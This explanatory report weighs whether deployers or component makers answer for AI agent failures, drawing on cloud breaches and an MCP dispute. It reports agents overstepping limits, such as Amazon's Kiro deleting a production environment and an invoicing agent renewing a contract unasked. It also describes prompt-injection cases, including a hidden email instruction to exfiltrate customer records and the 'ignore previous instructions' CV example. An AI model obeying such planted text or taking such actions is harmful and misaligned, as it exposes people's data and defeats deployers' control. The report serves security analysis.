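# Who answers for a flaw in an AI agent, and who answers for the damage it can reach

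## Flaws, blast radius and the parties in an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. It searches files, runs code, sends messages or changes records, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from chatbots. An agent keeps planning, acting and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person, while a chatbot answers a question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that the term has no settled definition. Most descriptions, though, are close to this one.

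Companies now connect agents to email, source code, payment systems and customer databases. Few of them build the whole agent. They rent a model from one firm, get the surrounding software from another, and connect the agent to services owned by other parties. So when an agent leaks a database, people can dispute both who is responsible for the weakness that allowed the leak and who is responsible for giving the weak component access to the whole database.

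### The parts and who stands behind them

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and illustrates them with an agent that files travel expenses. The model reads the receipts and works out what to do. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The tools are the email, calendar and expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files and systems it can access there, so the same agent poses different risks on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

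A model provider trains the model and usually serves it. The maker of an agent framework builds the harness (this report uses "framework" and "harness" for the same thing). United Nations University, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), describes the harness as the scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. OpenAI's guide for corporate security chiefs, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a harness provides no isolation of its own. Isolation comes from the environment and the controls around it.

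The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access. A tool is a function or connector through which the agent acts on another system, and its maker may be the framework company, a volunteer or the deployer's own staff. The resource owner controls that other system, such as a cloud host, mail service or customer database, and issues credentials and decides what each one permits.

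Industry bodies each classify these parties differently. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, lists developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties and users. The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, names eight roles in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), including separate ones for serving a model, supplying data and governing the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model* (2026) builds on a scheme of five roles: cloud, model, orchestrated-service and application providers, plus the AI customer. All three give the resource owner a small part, even though its permission system determines whether a key can open one record or all of them. Neither CoSAI nor the Cloud Security Alliance gives it a role of its own, and the Frontier Model Forum places it among third parties, such as merchants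 and host sites, that may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

One company can also hold several of these roles, and the mix varies by deployment. In what OpenAI calls an enterprise-managed agent, the customer manages the agent's software, credentials and access controls, and the provider runs only the model. In a platform-managed agent, the provider also runs the harness and must protect any credentials it stores, while the customer still chooses which data the agent may use and when someone must approve an action. OpenAI notes that in a hybrid, the customer remains responsible for any connector it operates, even when an agent on the provider's servers sends the request.

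### Flaw, reach and blast radius

Here, a flaw is a weakness in a component that lets an outsider take it over or mislead it, or that makes it act wrongly with no outsider involved. Flaws include coding errors, insecure designs and insecure defaults, such as a framework that ships with its approval step switched off.

A component's reach is everything it is technically able to read, change or send, whether or not its task needs it. Its blast radius is the harm that its failure or compromise could still cause despite the controls around it. An agent can have very wide reach and a small blast radius if dependable controls limit the harm.

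OpenAI's guide gives companies three measures for comparing deployments, two of which closely match these terms. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and where it can send things. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible once security controls are enforced. The third measure, the *maximum completed effect*, is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

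In that scheme, a limit shrinks the blast radius only if it is enforced outside the model. A mail server that rejects every outside address does this, but an instruction telling the agent not to email strangers does not, because anyone who can mislead the model can also persuade it to ignore the instruction. OpenAI similarly says that instructions guide behaviour, while independent controls contain it.

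### Why the flaw is hard to remove

Most arguments about agents centre on one flaw, prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The system, which was supposed to treat the CV as data, acts on the sentence as a command.

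Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the typed text to the database separately, so that it can never run as a command. David C argues that the same separation isn't possible in a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. Developers can train a model to favour its proper instructions, label outside text, or scan for attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks there is a good chance that none will ever prevent them as fully as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

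That is a prediction, and better models or designs might prove it wrong. But model makers' statements in 2026 were still cautious. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers, and says that even together these safeguards are no guarantee. The Frontier Model Forum advised in June against relying on detection alone. It also noted that an injection with limited effect in a tightly restricted agent could expose private data in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

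### Two older ideas

Computer scientists faced flaws they could not eliminate long before language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder write that no one knows how to build a system without flaws, so they offer eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. One is least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it makes improper uses of privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

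The other idea is the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), took the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and a user who learned its name entered it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

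Hardy asks who is to blame, and the answer makes it hard to treat flaws and access separately. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer finished it, and became wrong when somebody added the licence. In this case, the grant of access created the flaw rather than just enlarging the damage from an existing one. The compiler now held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

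Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would use the customer's token for the customer's output and its own token for the statistics, so the mix-up could not happen. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody has a comparable fix for the model itself. The resulting advice is to assume that an attacker who can steer the model could do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

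### One email, two set-ups

Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to answer customer emails. The model comes from one company and the framework from another. A connector links the agent to a hosted customer database, and the database host issues the access key. An attacker sends the shop an email about a late parcel. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the attacker has written instructions for the agent to collect every customer's details and send them to an address the attacker controls. The model follows the hidden instructions.

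In the wide set-up, the shop has given the agent a key to all 50,000 customer records and a mail tool that can send to any address. The agent queries the database, attaches the result to an email and sends it. The database and the mail service both received valid requests from an authorized account, and nobody broke into either.

In the narrow set-up, the key opens only the case the agent is working on, and the mail tool has no field for another address, so it can only reply to that case's customer. The same email still fools the model, but the database rejects the request for the customer list. At worst, the agent sends the contents of one record to the customer it concerns. That could still cause harm if the record holds internal notes or if a thief has taken over the customer's mailbox.

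A third arrangement shows why OpenAI bothers with separate measures. The shop keeps the wide access but has an employee approve every outgoing email.

| Set-up | Reachable surface | Maximum completed effect | Effective blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 50,000 records, any address | Sends out the whole customer list | 50,000 records |
| Wide, with approval of each email | 50,000 records, any address | Reads every record and drafts the email | Up to 50,000 records, if the approver clicks through or another way out exists |
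| Narrow | One record, one customer's address | Replies with the contents of that record | One record |

Data can also leave without an email. The Frontier Model Forum describes attacks in which an agent opens a web address that contains the stolen data. OpenAI makes the same objection to relying on approval in a very similar example, because approving the message does not undo the reading of sensitive records.

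Every party could have done something about the wide set-up. The model provider could have trained the model to resist such text more often. The framework maker could have shipped a mail tool that only replies. The database host could have offered keys for single cases. If it sells only all-or-nothing keys, the shop cannot build the narrow set-up unless it puts its own software in between. The shop could have chosen the smaller key, but the agent would have been less useful, since an agent confined to one case cannot notice that forty other customers are complaining about the same courier. The example also shows that it is hard to give the flaw a single severity score.

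### Three meanings of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement about cases like this arises because "responsible" has several meanings. A party can be responsible for *operating a control*, as the database host is for checking each key. It can be responsible for *answering for the result*, which means explaining to customers what happened and putting it right. Or it can be responsible for *paying* under a contract or a court's judgment, which lawyers call liability. These duties need not fall on the same party. The host might check every key correctly, yet the shop might still have to answer to its customers, and an insurer might pay for the damage.

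OpenAI's guide uses "responsible" in more than one sense within a few pages. It says a platform that stores credentials is responsible for protecting them, which is about operating a control. It also says the person or organisation that deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome", which sounds like answering for the result. Neither statement settles who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must compensate whom leaves out a good deal, including the duty to give an account.

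In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how computing erodes that duty through four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited for newer systems. The first is that so many people contribute to an outcome that blame is hard to assign. The second is that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable. The third is that people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the fourth is that owners of software enjoy their property without liability for it. The first barrier is built into the wide set-up, and "nobody can fully fix prompt injection" could easily become an instance of the second. It doesn't have to, because accepting that flaws are unavoidable can also be a reason to limit what each program can damage, as it was for Saltzer and Schroeder.

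Cloud companies publish a shared-responsibility model that divides security duties between provider and customer. It mostly covers who operates which controls. In SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue that agents need a model that also settles who can stop an action, who can prove what happened and who pays.

In the wide set-up, the model followed text it should have ignored, and a key gave access to 50,000 records for a job that needed one. Who should answer for the other 49,999 records, and who should pay? It could be the party that granted the access, the party that made the component that failed, or each for its own layer.

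## The case that whoever grants access answers for the damage

On one view, the shop answers for all 49,999 records, because it gave the agent the key and was the only party that knew what the customer table held. The company that trained the model did not know the key existed.

People who hold this view can agree that the maker should explain why the model obeyed a line of white text in an email, and should try to make that rarer. But they hold the shop responsible for the size of the loss, because the shop largely fixed it in advance when it chose which key to give the agent.

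The claim rests partly on what each party can know. A model provider sells the same model to hospitals, games studios and parcel shops, and cannot reliably tell which of them a leak would hurt most. It also can't tell what a particular agent's job includes. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to pay to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The company's rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means entering a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. The payment system works, but it could not catch the error without information about what the company had asked the agent to do.

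The rest of the argument is that every component fails sometimes. If nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, someone has to plan for attacks that succeed, and much of that planning is deciding what the agent can access. Limiting access also reduces the damage from failures that nobody predicted. A key that opens only one record limits the loss from an injected instruction, an ordinary mistake by the model, a bug in the framework or theft of the key. Better training of the model helps with the first two at most.

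Finally, only the deployer knows every tool and data source the agent can use. OpenAI warns that an agent with access to sensitive data can leak it once someone also gives the agent a tool that sends messages outside the company. The firm that wrote the mail tool does not know which databases its customers will connect to the same agent.

### The cloud model it comes from

Cloud companies faced a version of this question when they began renting out computers. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers everything from the locks on its buildings up to the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. A customer who rents a machine handles security "in" the cloud, which covers the machine's operating system, the applications, and the settings of the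 firewall that AWS supplies.

Some duties fall on both sides. AWS patches its own infrastructure and the customer patches its own applications. Each trains its own staff.

Microsoft set out its version in *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, a paper meant to show potential customers of Azure, its cloud service, where Microsoft's security controls ended and theirs began. The division depends on how much the customer rents. Infrastructure as a service provides a bare machine, platform as a service provides a managed base on which to build an application, and software as a service provides the finished application. CoreStack, a cloud-management vendor, counts seven of the ten responsibilities on Microsoft's chart as belonging to a customer who rents bare machines.

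Microsoft applies the same three types to AI in an e-book. A company can run its own model on Azure, build an application on models that Azure hosts, or buy Microsoft's ready-made Copilot assistant.

| Type of service | What the provider runs | What the customer still secures | Microsoft's AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Buildings, hardware, physical network | Operating system, applications, network settings, accounts, data | Own model on Azure: the customer secures the model, the data and the application |
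| Platform | The above, plus operating system and platform | Its own application, permissions, data | Azure-hosted model: the customer secures its application and how people use it |
| Software | The above, plus the application | Accounts, access, devices, data | Copilot: the customer secures its data and how people use the service |

The division of responsibility changes a lot down this table, but Microsoft says that customers always retain responsibility for data, endpoints (the devices people connect with), accounts and access management. Even a company that rents everything decides who has access and what they can see.

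The analogy with agents is weak in one respect, because a language model is less predictable than a storage service. A storage service follows its settings, so if a stranger can read a file, a setting allowed it. But a deployer can configure an agent exactly as the instructions recommend, and the model may still use its legitimate access for an outsider's purpose. A defender of the position would answer that this makes the deployer's choice of permissions matter more, because permissions are the part of the system that still works predictably.

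### How AI vendors apply it

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application connects it to data and plugins, and the usage layer covers how people use the result. Whoever performs the work at each layer is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft says the platform layer must have a safety system that filters harmful instructions before they reach the model, and it builds such systems into its own services. It advises companies to start with ready-made products because these leave the customer with the least to secure.

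Yet in its general cloud guidance Microsoft also lists "mitigating prompt injection risks" among the customer's duties. Both sides therefore have a duty towards the same flaw, and Microsoft doesn't specify how much filtering is enough before the rest becomes the customer's responsibility. If "mitigating" means limiting what a misled AI model can do, the customer's duty follows directly from the cloud model. If it means stopping injections from working, Microsoft has given the job to customers, who can't retrain the AI model. Microsoft's Azure security guidance partly supports both readings, since it recommends that customers give agents narrow, short-lived credentials, have a person review external data transfers, and keep testing their systems against attacks.

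OpenAI divides responsibility according to who runs the agent, so the provider has more duties when it runs the platform as well as the model. Responsibility for infrastructure and for keeping customers' systems separate then "often shifts" to the provider, which must also enforce the permissions attached to any stored credentials. The customer must still restrict those permissions and check that the restrictions work.

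The two companies therefore agree about permissions, although Microsoft divides the system by layer and OpenAI by operator. OpenAI goes further in making the deployer responsible for the outcome, but it acknowledges that customers may be unable to see parts of a provider's infrastructure. For that reason, it advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. A company that deploys a platform-managed agent answers to some extent for controls it cannot inspect.

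Both companies sell models, and a division that leaves the outcome with the customer is convenient for them. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to see how the division holds up when something breaks. (CoSAI builds its own framework on earlier shared-responsibility models for AI, with more roles.)

### The Kiro interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells by subscription and its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions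 of the engineers operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Its spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

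Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, and a senior employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

Amazon's reply makes only the access argument, which explains part of what happened. Anyone holding that role could have deleted the environment. But the role doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete it, and Amazon gives no reason in its statement. It can be true both that Kiro made a bad decision and that a permission that should not have existed let it carry the decision out.

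"User error" also leaves it unclear who the user was. If the role was broader than people expected, somebody at Amazon had set it up that way or failed to notice. Under the access position, the organisation that grants access is responsible, which here means the employer rather than the individual engineer. Amazon's remedy fits this reading better than the phrase "user error" does. It made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. In OpenAI's terms, this lowers the maximum completed effect, because neither an engineer nor an agent can finish a destructive change without someone else's decision. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not defined "peer" or said whether the rule covers production access for an agent. If a second agent counts as a peer, the rule is much weaker.

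The case is a limited test of who should answer to whom. Amazon made the agent, deployed it and owned the system it deleted, so Amazon is responsible under every theory. The label "user error" still matters commercially, because it takes the blame off the product that Amazon sells. Fortune (2026) reported a similar struggle over wording. Internal Amazon documents at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference to AI was gone by the time of the meeting. If a customer had been using Amazon's agent and it had deleted the customer's own system, the same explanation would have left the customer to bear the whole loss.

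### Capital One

Older cloud breaches make a better test, because the provider and the customer were different companies. In 2019 an outsider, Paige Thompson, took data on about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank that stored it on AWS. Alert Logic, a security vendor, describes the reported method as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request the attacker could not send directly. Thompson did this through a web application firewall (a filter in front of a website) that the bank had misconfigured.

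The firewall was another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Programs on a rented AWS machine can ask a local metadata service for temporary credentials. The attacker got the firewall to make that request and pass on the result, and the credentials gave access to storage that a firewall doesn't need to read. The bank was responsible for both the misconfigured firewall and its overly broad role. Amazon said that AWS had "functioned as designed".

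The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, took a similar view and fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving significant operations to the cloud without an effective risk assessment and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time. It also cited the design of some network security controls, according to Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020). CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve ordered the bank's board to submit a plan for better controls within 90 days. ORX News counted dozens of lawsuits against the bank and more than $100 million in clean-up costs. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

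This supports the position less clearly than it seems to, because the OCC supervises banks. It was judging how Capital One managed its risks, so its silence about AWS doesn't show that AWS did all it should have. Some of the people whose data Thompson took sued Amazon as well.

In November 2019, about four months after the bank disclosed the theft, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. It requires a program to obtain a session token first, using a kind of request that most forgery attacks cannot produce. But customers could keep using the old version, so at first they were protected only if they switched it off.

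### Snowflake

Snowflake hosts databases for other companies. In spring 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to sign in to its customers' accounts and steal data. SecurityWeek reported that about 165 organisations were affected, citing Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the thefts. Malware on computers that Snowflake didn't own had collected the passwords, some as far back as 2020. Mandiant traced every incident it handled to compromised customer credentials. According to TechTarget, the credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used were known to have been exposed before, and none of the affected customers' systems required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password.

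Snowflake's security chief, Brad Jones, rejected claims that a fault in the platform had caused the thefts. ITPro's *Snowflake data breach claims spark war of words over culpability* (2024) describes the company as blaming customers for not using two-factor authentication. Snowflake and the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike said in a joint statement that they had found no evidence of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of Snowflake's platform. The final investigations confirmed this.

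Under the cloud model, the customers had not used a control that they were responsible for operating. Changing passwords would have stopped many of the sign-ins, and requiring a second factor would probably have stopped most of them.

Snowflake's own announcements complicate this. On 2 June it told organisations to enforce multi-factor authentication on all accounts, but it had not yet made that simple to do. Five weeks later it announced a new policy feature that let an administrator require it of every user in an account. Before then, customers who routed sign-ins through their own identity system could have required a second factor there, and others could have restricted which networks were allowed to connect. Snowflake already relied on multi-factor authentication to protect its own corporate and production systems. It explained that the thieves had also been able to enter a former employee's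 demo account because that account lacked the protections on those systems.

In June Snowflake also said it was developing a plan to require such controls. A writer at ThreatDown, a security vendor, was baffled by the statement. The plan then came in stages:

- From October 2024, new accounts enforced multi-factor authentication by default for human users.
- In December 2024, Snowflake announced that it would block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025.
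- The final stage later moved to August–October 2026, under the schedule in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. It also bars programs that sign in on their own, as an agent might, from using passwords at all.

People whose data the thieves took have sued both Snowflake and its clients. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups related federal cases, listed AT&T, Advance Auto Parts, Cricket Wireless and Ticketmaster as defendants alongside Snowflake. In October 2025 a federal judge in Montana let parents and students from the Los Angeles school district pursue negligence and consumer-protection claims against Snowflake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Snowflake's clients Ticketmaster and LendingTree must also face claims, Grande (2025) reported in *Snowflake,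 Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*.

These rulings allow the claims to go ahead, but the judge has not found that Snowflake was negligent. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently ended one group's claims against Snowflake because both sides had asked for it. Still, Snowflake has not been able to end the litigation early by pointing to its customers' settings.

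### Whether the providers could have acted sooner

A later fix is weak evidence of earlier fault. Companies learn from incidents, and they would make fewer fixes if everyone treated each one as an admission of fault. It matters more whether the provider could have made the fix before the incident and how burdensome that would have been.

Snowflake was able to require multi-factor authentication, which was an old technique that the company used internally. But many customers had software that signed in with only a password, and it would stop working on the day Snowflake enforced the rule. Snowflake said it was phasing in the change to give all customers a workable way to migrate, and it attributed its last extension, from August to October 2026, to customers' complaints about complexity. Its best defence against the charge of delay is that customers wanted more time even after a theft from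 165 organisations, and would hardly have welcomed the rule before one. That defence is weaker for new accounts, which had no old software to break. Snowflake could have given those accounts a safer default years earlier with little trouble for anyone.

Amazon answered that AWS had worked as designed. That rules out a malfunction, but a design can be insecure, and AWS changed this one within months.

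Neither provider can rely on the argument from knowledge. AWS did not need to know what Capital One stored to make its credentials harder to steal, and Snowflake did not need to know whether a table held concert tickets or bank records to ask for a second factor. Only the customer can judge which records a job requires, but a provider can tell that a password alone is poor protection for a database.

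But neither change would have reduced what a thief could read after getting in. The firewall's role would still have had access to the bank's storage, and a stolen Snowflake login would still have given access to whatever the customer had allowed that user to see. The position holds up well on this point, because the customers' permissions affected how much each takeover exposed, while the providers' defaults affected how likely a takeover was.

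For agents, the position is most convincing if the deployer answers only for access it could reasonably have withheld. If the shop's database host sold keys for single cases, the shop had a choice. If the host sold only a key to everything, the shop could still have done without the agent, but it is harder to say that the shop alone set the size of the loss. Whether deployers use narrow keys when they can get them is a separate, empirical question. A maker that relies on deployers to use narrow keys can still ship a risky design, which is the complaint in the dispute over the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

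## The case that whoever makes the flawed component answers for the damage

The opposing view is that the companies that built the weak part should answer for the damage, including the other 49,999 records, because only they could have made the part stronger. The shop could have done little about the hidden text in the email. It did not train the model and cannot retrain it. It bought a product for reading customers' emails, and the product followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in one.

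The most practical argument for holding the maker responsible is that one repair can protect every customer. If a framework ships with a mail tool that can send to any address, its maker can change that default once, and every customer gets the safer version with the next update. Otherwise each customer has to notice the danger, understand it and build a defence. If 10,000 companies try and 95 percent succeed, 500 are still exposed to an attack that the maker's change would have stopped.

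Buyers also can't easily tell how secure a component is. They can compare prices and features, but a demonstration won't show how often a model obeys planted text or how a framework handles a malformed setting. A maker who works on security for an extra year therefore has a product that looks much like a rival's, but reaches the market a year later. If the rival also doesn't have to pay for the breaches, it has little reason to improve its security.

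Makers sell agents to be connected to company data, which weakens the access position's objection that the shop made the loss large. A manufacturer of faulty brakes can't ask to pay less because the car was full, since cars are meant to carry passengers. But this job needed only one record, so the agent had no need for most of the records it could reach. The comparison therefore supports holding the maker responsible for damage that ordinary use makes possible, but is weaker for access that no sensible deployment would grant.

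### Software liability before agents

People made these arguments about software long before anyone connected a language model to a database. In April 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, began the Secure by Design campaign with other US and foreign agencies. The agencies asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to make products safe.

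Software companies often publish a hardening guide, which lists the settings that a customer should tighten. CISA suggested that products arrive with those settings already tight, along with a "loosening guide" explaining the risk of relaxing each one, and this matters a good deal for agents. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge, with no penalty for falling short, to work towards seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords.

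The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 went further, proposing to shift liability for insecure software onto the companies that sell it. The administration wanted Congress to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk settings. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbour from liability.

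That requires someone to say how much care is enough. *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), written for Lawfare by the legal scholar Jim Dempsey, proposes an answer. As a minimum standard, a maker would be liable for harm caused by any weakness on a list of known, readily avoidable ones, such as a password written into the code. Courts would judge subtler design defects case by case, and a maker could earn protection from those claims by showing it had followed good development practices. The scheme addresses the industry's usual complaint that all software has bugs by treating the easily avoidable ones differently from the rest.

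No liability law had passed when the administration left office in January 2025. The next administration has loosened even a milder rule, which required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they developed it securely. President Trump's executive order of June 2025 dropped a plan for CISA to check the evidence behind those attestations. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Secure by Design survived mainly as voluntary guidance and as an argument that security researchers could use against a vendor, as some did against Anthropic in April 2026.

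### How MCP starts a local program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool, such as a customer database search, and an MCP client is the part of the AI application that communicates with the server. Most developers don't write the client themselves. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that 81.1% of the applications studied used an official software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, while the rest had their own implementation of the client layer.

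An MCP server can run elsewhere on the network or on the same machine as the application. For servers on the same machine, MCP has a local transport called stdio, named after the standard input and output channels that programs use to exchange text. The application launches the server as a subprocess and sends messages over those channels, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026).

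The application launches the server using a configuration setting that holds a command and its arguments, much as a person would type them into a terminal. The SDK passes the command to the operating system and waits for a reply in MCP's format. If the program that started isn't an MCP server, the connection fails and the application gets an error, but only after the operating system has run the command.

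This is harmless as long as the developer writes the command. But some web applications let visitors connect their own tools, and may copy whatever a visitor supplies into that setting. The visitor can then run programs on the application's machine with the application's permissions.

### What OX Security found

According to Muncaster's *AI Autopsy* (2026), OX Security, which sells software-security products, came across the problem while examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. Its researchers notified Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published their findings on 15 April. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, they describe a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP and call on Anthropic to adopt a secure-by-design architecture.

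In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security reports running its own commands on six live platforms. One was Letta AI, a service for building agents. Letta's web page offered only network connections to MCP servers, but its own servers also accepted a local connection if someone altered the request in transit. LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked, so an attacker could submit a command without logging in. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet, although its makers had designed it for local use.

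In the attack on Windsurf, a coding tool, a malicious website used prompt injection to feed hidden instructions to Windsurf's agent, which then edited its own MCP configuration file. Windsurf ran the new command without asking the user. OX also submitted a harmless test server to eleven marketplaces where developers find MCP servers. Nine published it, GitHub's rejected it, and Cline's never replied, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability*.

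The research led to more than ten entries rated high or critical in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OX's summary table lists ten products, two of them under the same CVE number, presumably by mistake, and only three had a patch at the time. OX had gone through more than 30 separate disclosures to get that far, which supports the argument for repair at the source.

The estimates of scale are less solid. OX counted 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that the 200,000 figure is an extrapolation. The 150 million downloads don't measure how many machines are exposed, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. The six platforms and nine marketplaces are better evidence because the researchers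 tested them directly.

OX's announcement also describes new features in its product that detect this pattern in customers' code, so OX had a commercial reason to make the problem sound large. But the companies that rejected its conclusion did not deny that the commands ran.

### "By design"

Most of the replies gave a version of the same answer. According to OX's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic told OX that this was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. VentureBeat more cautiously attributes the "secure default" description to OX, and says the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected".

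LangChain, whose agent framework passes commands to Anthropic's SDK, said application authors are responsible for checking input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, another widely used library, said "We don't consider this a vulnerability", because the specification calls for starting a subprocess. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replied that users must accept changes to the configuration file. Google called the behaviour in its command-line tool a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. TechTalks reported that Microsoft also described the behaviour as expected.

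Nine days after OX first wrote to Anthropic, the company added advice to its documentation to use stdio adapters with caution. OX's researchers said this fixed nothing. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat that the change was a meaningful step but that "guidance is not an architectural control".

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that the SDK doesn't try to protect an application from a malicious local server, because a server that someone has started can already run any code it likes. The policy also warns that the transport "is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't confine the programs it starts. The project's *Security Best Practices* says that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable" and gives the makers of client applications several duties. An application that installs local servers in one click must show the user the whole command, warn that it is dangerous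 and get explicit approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox.

There is a good technical argument for this. The stdio transport exists to launch programs on the machine of whoever wrote the setting. In this model, anyone who can edit the setting has authority to run programs there. If the SDK allowed only a few commands, the transport would no longer do its job, and an attacker could often do the same damage through one of the allowed commands.

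In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) adds that many developer tools work the same way. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which also sells security products. Jupyter, which scientists use to run code in notebooks, has for about a decade read a file that names the program to launch, and nobody calls that a critical vulnerability. Git, which tracks versions of source code, automatically runs scripts in a certain folder, and that isn't a vulnerability either. But in 2024 researchers found a vulnerability that let a malicious project write its own scripts into the folder while someone was copying the project. For Hirschberg, the flaw is always the route by which untrusted input reaches the command, and OX had found real flaws of that kind in the applications.

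### Whether a risky default is a flaw

Both sides agree that the SDK runs whatever it receives, that strangers must not control that input, and that several applications let them. They disagree about who is at fault when a function is safe with trusted input but dangerous with any other, and doesn't warn developers of the difference. The maintainers think the developer makes the error by passing it a stranger's text, while OX thinks a function that makes this error so easy is itself defective.

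Hirschberg's comparisons don't settle that. They show that the design is common, but a common design can still be bad. Hirschberg rates MCP's protection as middling and finds that two of the other tools, including one feature of Visual Studio Code, have none.

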